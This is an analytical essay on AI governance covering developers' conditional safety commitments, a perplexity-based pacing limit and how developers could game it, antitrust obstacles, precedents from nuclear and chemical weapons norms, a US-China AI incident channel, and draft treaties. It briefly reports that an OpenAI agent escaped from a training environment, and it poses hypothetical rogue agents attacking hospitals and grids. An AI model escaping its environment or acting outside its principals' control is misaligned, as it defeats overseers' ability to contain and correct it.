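Anthropic went further in the third version of its policy, in February 2026. It had previously promised not to train a model beyond a threshold unless adequate safeguards were in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts some of the most demanding safeguards in the second group. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised more openness,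 with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of its safety work.

A reasonable argument supports these clauses. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer does worst by holding back while its rival races. A promise to hold back whatever rivals do isn't very believable, and a company that makes one will probably break it under pressure. A conditional promise is easier to keep, and it rewards rivals for joining.

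Conditional promises can also fail together. Suppose three developers have such clauses and a fourth has no framework. When the fourth releases an unprotected model, the other three may all relax their safeguards, and the least careful company will have set the standard for everyone. The same could happen by mistake if one developer misjudged a rival's safeguards and the others responded to its change. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts and announce the adjustment reduces this danger. Such clauses should also require the developer to publish its evidence, give notice before the change takes effect, and restore the safeguard if the rival adopts one.

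### Chinese developers

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but none of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded came from a Chinese company. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the government. Their promises included testing their models for dangers and protecting data. These promises cover similar subjects to Western ones but are vaguer about what would make a company stop.

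In October 2026, Moonshot took a more concrete step with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying that it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain it would otherwise have made.

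The choice of method was sensible because Moonshot published the weights in November. Anyone who downloads a model can delete an external filter, whereas restoring missing knowledge takes further training. But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The episode is evidence that a Chinese developer will accept a lower score for the sake of safety, though it doesn't show that Moonshot would withhold a model altogether, as a promise to stop would require.

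### From separate promises to a common pace

Researchers proposed coordinated pauses well before AI companies took up the idea. *Coordinated Pausing*, published in 2023, describes a scheme that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies other developers, who pause related work as well. They resume after studying the capability and putting precautions in place. The weakest version of the scheme relies on public pressure and the strongest on law. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

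On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They worried that automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). These would include ways to verify that every company was slowing down at the same time.

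The signatories asked for a way to slow development, but they didn't call for a pause, promise one themselves, or name a capability at which anyone should slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*.

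| Employer | Signatories on July 28 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

By August 2 the total had reached 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. But people signed as individuals, which committed no company to anything. Nearly half of the signatures came from Anthropic, and at most 18 of the first day's names came from Chinese developers.

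Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage helps to explain why the signatures still matter. People whose profession has trained them to regard something as unacceptable take that view with them when they change jobs, so norms spread from one organisation to another. A laboratory that wanted to race through a dangerous stage of development would need many of the signatories to do the work. Their support for a coordinated slowdown makes it harder to defy one openly, though there is no way to know how many would resign in protest.

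Two months later, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord commits the companies to supervise their work but does not require them to slow it. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

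### A limit measured by perplexity

A common pace needs a common speedometer. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

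loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), and perplexity = e^loss.

Pachocki suggested that developers commit to capability limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit based on it would set a minimum. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

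On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded this into a proposal that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. In their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the limits are meant to control the pace of development rather than end it.

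Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Without these details, developers can't yet follow or violate the proposal.

Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that developers already track. It has kept falling as models improved, while many other benchmarks have become too easy. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a cap on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) would miss. An employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026).

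The numbers are hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledged. One reason is that developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 500 tokens, its average loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other uses 400 longer tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

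Gaming the measure is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would spot this at once, but subtler versions exist. Suppose the limit is a perplexity of 7.5 and a developer's model is at 7.39, which makes it too capable. If the developer makes the model give 1 percent of the tokens in the test a thousandth of their proper probability, its perplexity rises to 7.92 and it passes with almost all its abilities intact. Larsen and colleagues conclude that either everyone relies on good faith or competent auditors must read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out what the developer has hidden.

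The most serious objection is that perplexity leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI's published figures also show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as thezvi points out. A 2023 agreement not to go below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. The limit would constrain developers more today, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

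Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. A limit on loss could therefore shift effort from a safer stage of training to a more dangerous one.

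Developers could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If somebody stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. In Gan's model, chips that pile up during a pause create the same problem. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods, though compliance with that limit would be much harder to check than a single number.

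They nevertheless support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that a flawed standard can be amended and that even a temporary delay provides more time. This is persuasive if developers treat perplexity as one limit among several. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what the others might cover: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. If perplexity were the only limit, the figures for GPT-4o and o3 suggest that developers could comply with it and keep racing.

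So far, developers have reciprocated disclosure but not restraint. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, and Anthropic published its own about two weeks later. Constantin reports, from OpenAI's own account, that the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost", after one of its agents escaped from a training environment in September. No other developer is known to have paused in response.

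### The antitrust obstacle

Competing AI developers that agree to slow down may violate American antitrust law, because they are agreeing to offer their customers less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

On September 3, 2026, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the developers to work together on pacing AI development, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Fifteen days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

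Speeches alone look like a weak basis for the antitrust case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts pointing to an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. Courts generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. That protection should cover *Pacing the Frontier*, which is a request to the US government.

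A direct agreement to stop at a certain capability would be riskier under antitrust law, and a safety rationale might not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Two laboratories that agreed to delay their next models because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

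The companies' leaders disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for safety talks could also give companies cover to agree on prices or keep out newcomers. But guidance would not bind a private plaintiff, so a cautious company lawyer might still advise against any agreement that delayed a product.

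For now, it is legally safer for each developer to announce its own limit and for an independent body to publish the measurements. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as limits that developers could adopt individually. Individual limits create a weaker norm, because no developer can count on another's promise. Developers can share test methods and incident reports with less legal risk, because sharing them does not by itself restrict what anyone sells.

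### How fast a norm works

A norm works fastest inside a company that already follows it. A developer that tests a model before release and finds that it has crossed a threshold can withhold the model before any harm begins, without waiting for anyone outside to detect or confirm the problem.

Even then, the company has to know what its own systems are doing. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing. OpenAI could not apply its framework to the incident until then.

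When a company departs from a norm, the response depends on outsiders noticing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available on March 25, 2025, without the safety report that many people thought it had promised. This was an easy case because anyone could see that the report was missing, and journalists noticed within days. Even so, people had been using the model for about three weeks before Google published a short report, the first safety information to appear. In late August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

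Outsiders are much less likely to notice a secret training run, a weakened test or a model that a company uses only internally. The person most likely to notice is an employee, who must then decide whether to risk their career by reporting it. Customers, recruits and rivals then each decide whether to act. Nobody has the authority to order the company to stop, and losing staff or contracts may take months to hurt it. This kind of pressure can correct slow lapses, such as missing reports and overdue frameworks. But if a company releases a dangerous model's weights, people will have copied them before the first critical article appears.

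## Norms and talks between governments

Governments sometimes observe limits that no court can enforce. A state usually holds back at first for immediate reasons, such as fear of retaliation or of losing an ally. Other states notice and come to expect the same restraint next time. If the restraint lasts, armed forces plan around it, and a leader who wants to abandon it has to overrule officials, upset allies and explain the decision to voters. By then the norm itself adds some restraint, though it is hard to say how much because the original reasons for holding back usually remain.

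### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on August 9, 1945. In the early years, few people in Washington thought such weapons were off-limits. President Truman said in November 1950 that he was considering them for Korea, and the British prime minister flew over to object. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". By September 1964 President Johnson told voters that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". The norm took about two decades to form. It has since held through wars that nuclear powers lost, including Vietnam for the United States and Afghanistan for the Soviet Union.

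Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to feel a real inhibition against using nuclear weapons. They did not use them even against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam and, in 1991, Iraq. Weaker states seem to have counted on this restraint. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, apparently without fearing a nuclear response.

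Sceptics answer that leaders were merely prudent. Korea and Vietnam had few targets suited to a nuclear bomb, and the Soviet Union might have retaliated on an ally's behalf. An experiment published in 2013 found that the public's inhibition about nuclear use weakens as the military advantage grows. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed.

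No state has broken the norm against using nuclear weapons, so other states have only had to respond to threats. After Russia hinted at nuclear use in Ukraine, the G20 group of large economies, which includes Russia, declared in November 2022 that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Russia kept hinting but did not use one. Washington had also warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, so either the norm or the American warning could explain Russia's restraint.

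### A century of chemical weapons

The norm against chemical weapons took much longer to form, and states have broken it repeatedly. In 1899 a group of states meeting in The Hague agreed not to fire projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, which arguably did not break the agreement because it covered only projectiles. By 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a full ban with inspectors, took effect only in 1997, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023.

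| Breach | How others responded | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Germany at Ypres, April 1915 | Britain used gas at Loos | 5 months |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions over the invasion; it added none for the gas | No specific response |
| Iraq against Iran, from 1983 | The UN Security Council condemned the attacks in 1984 and named Iraq in 1986, without sanctions | Up to 3 years |
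| Syria at Ghouta, August 2013 | The United States threatened strikes; Washington and Moscow agreed that Syria would give up its stockpile | 24 days to the agreement |
| Syria at Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | The United States fired 59 missiles at an air base | 3 days |

Most of the victims in this table had no gas of their own, which supports the view that deterrence explains much of the restraint in using it. Germany and Britain both held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Chemical weapons are also less useful than they look, because the wind can blow the gas back and trained soldiers have masks.

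Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), thinks this leaves too much unexplained. Armies have adopted many other weapons that were unreliable or that the enemy also had. Price argues that the stigma on gas made officers reluctant to train with it and prepare for it, so it was seldom ready when they might have wanted it. American planners considered using gas in the invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945, when Japan had little ability to retaliate, but the United States did not use it.

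Both readings have some merit, but the sceptical one makes restraint on AI look less likely. If states gave up poison gas partly because they could win without it, they will find it much harder to give up a technology they expect to decide the next war.

The norm against using nuclear weapons does not restrain states from building them, and nine have done so. A norm against letting AI launch missiles could be equally successful without slowing the race to build stronger models.

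Clarity helped both norms. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. AI capability rises gradually, so such a norm would work best against a distinct act, such as letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Even a norm of this kind will come too late if it takes 20 years to form, because leads in the AI competition last for months.

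### Summit declarations and military AI

Governments have signed several statements on AI since 2023, none of them binding.

| Statement | Who joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023: call to action on military AI | About 60 states, including the US and China | Russia, which had no invitation |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023: frontier AI may cause catastrophic harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia again |
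| Seoul, May 2024: ministers will work on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended |
| Seoul, September 2024: blueprint for military AI | About 60 states, including the US | China |
| Paris, February 2025: inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China | The US and Britain |
| A Coruña, February 2026: human responsibility for AI weapons, with testing and training | 35 of the 85 states present | The US and China |
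| New Delhi, February 2026: wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Few of those attending |

The civilian summits changed some conduct. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and the Seoul summit produced the company commitments described in the previous section. But no government is known to have delayed a model because of a declaration. Both great powers supported the New Delhi text partly because it required so little of them.

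The great powers have backed away from commitments on military AI. In 2023 the United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which asks states to test these systems and keep them under a responsible chain of command. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia. The declaration changed little in Washington because the Pentagon had required senior officials to review many autonomous weapons since 2012. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries remained free.

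The narrowest pledge is probably the most useful. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The pledge draws the kind of line Schelling had in mind. But neither side gave up much by agreeing, because neither was known to want AI making that decision, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

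### Two bodies at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's effects, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Both cover only civilian AI. The assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

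The panel can give governments a common account of the evidence, which negotiators would need before agreeing on thresholds. It cannot inspect a laboratory or order anyone to stop, and no developer or state is known to have changed its conduct because of it. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China has been building its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promises developing countries a share in the technology.

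### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The American and Chinese governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but they achieved little. By May 2026 the case for trying again was stronger. American models were finding security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before that month's Beijing summit that Chinese models would soon match the American ones. It also argued that criminals could misuse either country's models anywhere.

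After the Trump-Xi summit, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Washington issued no matching statement at first, as CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did say the two sides would discuss a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks.

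In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side in talks with China, and that China was still deciding which officials to send. Beijing wanted technical discussions rather than political ones.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on September 20, after the July attack on Hugging Face had made the subject more pressing. The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. The American trade representative said that export controls on chips, which Beijing had pressed hardest to reopen, were excluded.

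The next day, the proposal still needed Trump's approval, according to *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026). Trump's public comments that week were not encouraging. On September 24, just before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China took the same position. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

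The White House announced the deal the following day, and China confirmed it on September 26. The two governments would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which match closely except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

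On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi nevertheless met again on November 19, for an hour in Shenzhen. This is mildly encouraging, because China has often responded to American moves by cancelling talks.

Xi called there for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. Trump spoke of cooperation on superintelligence but also told the wider Asia-Pacific meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible, since a president can reject rules written by many countries and still want private talks with his country's main rival.

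The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

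The broad version would require a person to take part whenever AI helps choose a target, while the narrow one would let a general approve an offensive and leave thousands of individual strikes to software. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds without reading them. China's account, in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), says Xi called for human control of AI in general, but it contains no military pledge. Until both governments publish the same wording, the only source for the agreement is an American official's report of a conversation, which makes it weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement.

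### Is the incident channel operating?

The United States and China apparently have not yet opened a direct channel for serious AI incidents. On November 10 Bessent said the two sides "had agreed to establish" one, in the paraphrase of The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described it as planned. Xinhua's report from Shenzhen does not mention it. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open, named the office that will answer it, or published what would trigger an alert.

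Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had suggested answers to all of this months earlier in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Under their proposal, the State Department would run the American end of the channel, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with the leading laboratories. China's foreign ministry would be the counterpart, working with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes tend to close military channels first.

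One proposed trigger is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This would cover stolen weights spreading among criminals or an agent attacking power grids in several countries. It would exclude gradual problems and might exclude a break-in at a single company.

They would also keep attacks attributed to a state off the line, so that officials don't spend an emergency trading accusations. But a call would be most useful in the first hours, when nobody may know whether a state is responsible. A better rule would be to accept any incident whose cause is unclear and move it elsewhere once there is good evidence of a deliberate attack.

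### What a hotline can do

A hotline can shorten two of the four steps in the earlier breakdown of response time, confirming and deciding. A government that sees an attack coming from the other country can ask about it directly instead of waiting for its spies to find out.

Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese servers attacks American hospitals, and Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing ordered it. Washington learns almost nothing from a bare denial, since a guilty government would deny it too. Server logs and instructions for shutting the agent down are better evidence. If an innocent government would send them 70 percent of the time and a guilty one 10 percent, their arrival lowers the chance of guilt to

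(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 6 percent.

If no reply arrives, the chance rises to 56 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the people using the channel need technical knowledge and permission to share it. They also show the danger that, once two governments have a channel that is supposed to work, an unanswered message looks like a sign of guilt.

China has left many such messages unanswered. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, review the record since the two countries set up a presidential phone link in 1998. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In February 2023, China's defence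 minister refused a call about the balloon that the United States had just shot down. The defence line did work in late 2020, when America's top general used it to assure Beijing that Trump was not about to start a crisis before the election.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese officials think that hotlines encourage American risk-taking, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, and quick reassurance would waste that chance. Junior officials are afraid to speak to foreigners until the leadership has decided on a position, which can take days.

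An AI channel might avoid some of these problems. An agent that has escaped its developer's control threatens both countries, and neither gains much by leaving the other uncertain. The call that worked in 2020 came when Beijing itself feared an attack. Freeman and McFarland also relay risk researcher Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text line with a button to acknowledge a message without replying to it. A duty officer could press the button without waiting for the leadership.

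Speed would still be a problem. Elmgren and Koh note that the existing defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That is eight times as long as the six-hour cyberattack in the earlier example, so the attack would be over before the call could take place. Even a good channel would mostly help after an attack, such as by warning other targets or preventing retaliation against the wrong party.

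A hotline also cannot detect incidents. A government can pass on only what it knows, and it often depends on its companies to tell it. Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' systems for reporting incidents at home are underdeveloped. If a laboratory takes days to realise that its own agents are behind an attack, its government will have nothing to report until then.

Whoever controls the system still decides whether to act. The proposed channel is voluntary and carries no enforceable commitments, so a government that receives a warning may do nothing, and one that causes an incident may not disclose it. The channel would be least useful against deliberate cheating, because a state hiding a forbidden training run could gain a few more weeks by answering every question promptly and politely.

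### Do talks lead to binding limits or replace them?

Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August. Supporters of the dialogue can cite this sequence, but it doesn't show that the first agreement led to the second, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the two governments into wanting both.

A more convincing argument is that talks produce what a treaty would need. Negotiators cannot limit dangerous AI incidents or capabilities until they agree on how to define them, and each side needs officials who know their counterparts. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would begin with shared definitions and routine exchanges, then add procedures for reporting incidents to each other and reviewing them afterwards. Their model is the maritime consultation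 agreement that the two militaries signed in 1998. They conclude from such precedents that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practice.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a longer sequence of steps to the UN Security Council on September 23. Countries would start with something all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's promises, and only then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, which are easier because they require no verification, but their channel therefore gives them no practice at verifying each other's promises.

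The argument against talks is that they let leaders look responsible while giving up little. Freeman and McFarland observe that Beijing often negotiates crisis channels after a confrontation to repair relations, then ignores them in the next one. Similarly, a US president who wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" can cite the talks whenever somebody asks for rules. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

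Weak institutions could produce the same result even if both leaders are sincere. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, adds that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, so American proposals have made up much of it.

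So far the evidence favours the sceptics. In the seven months after the Beijing summit, the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel, and Bessent reported that their leaders had agreed on a principle about military decisions. None of this has visibly changed what either country builds or deploys. Washington keeps the chip controls, the one measure that does restrain an actor, out of the talks.

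Still, seven months is short by the standard of the nuclear and chemical norms, and the next steps would take little effort. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the offices that will answer the line, agree on a definition of an incident and order a weekly test message. Neither government has yet given up any secrecy or prestige for the sake of the arrangement, as one would by reporting an accident at one of its own laboratories before the other side noticed.

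## Drafting a treaty and bringing it into force

The United States and China are not negotiating a treaty on frontier AI, but researchers have drafted several. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles, each with a commentary. The researchers call the numbers in it guesses, but including them makes the draft easier to test than a statement of principles.

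### What to limit

A treaty could limit how much computing power goes into training, who holds the chips, what research people do, what models can do, or how companies release them. MIRI's draft limits the first three. It counts training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) and measures groups of chips against Nvidia's H100.

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
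| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Developers already train models above the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train larger ones.

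The chip rule supports the training rule by limiting how fast anyone can train a model on an unmonitored cluster. The largest such cluster, sixteen H100s, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its owner could train small models freely, since 10²² FLOP would take about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training methods also improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

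Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can predict a model's abilities confidently before training it. A limit on release avoids this problem because testers can examine the finished model. But by then a dangerous model may already exist, and somebody could steal it or use it privately.

### Letting test results decide

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold triggers an examination instead of a ban. A developer above the threshold must give a public body, such as a national AI safety institute, deep access to the model at set intervals during training. Accredited private auditors can check the company's security and management. If the institutes conclude that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the developer's government must make it pause. The treaty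 would ideally cover military models too.

Governments that disagree about the danger could sign the same treaty if it stopped nobody until a test went badly. But such a treaty requires tests that governments can trust. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to make evaluations reliable and comprehensive, and they quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

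It also leaves time for a dangerous model to keep training. If the institutes test a model every 30 days and need ten days to reach a decision, a model that becomes dangerous the day after a test could train for another 39 days before anyone orders a pause. MIRI's ceiling avoids this delay because it applies before training starts, but it also stops models that would have been harmless.

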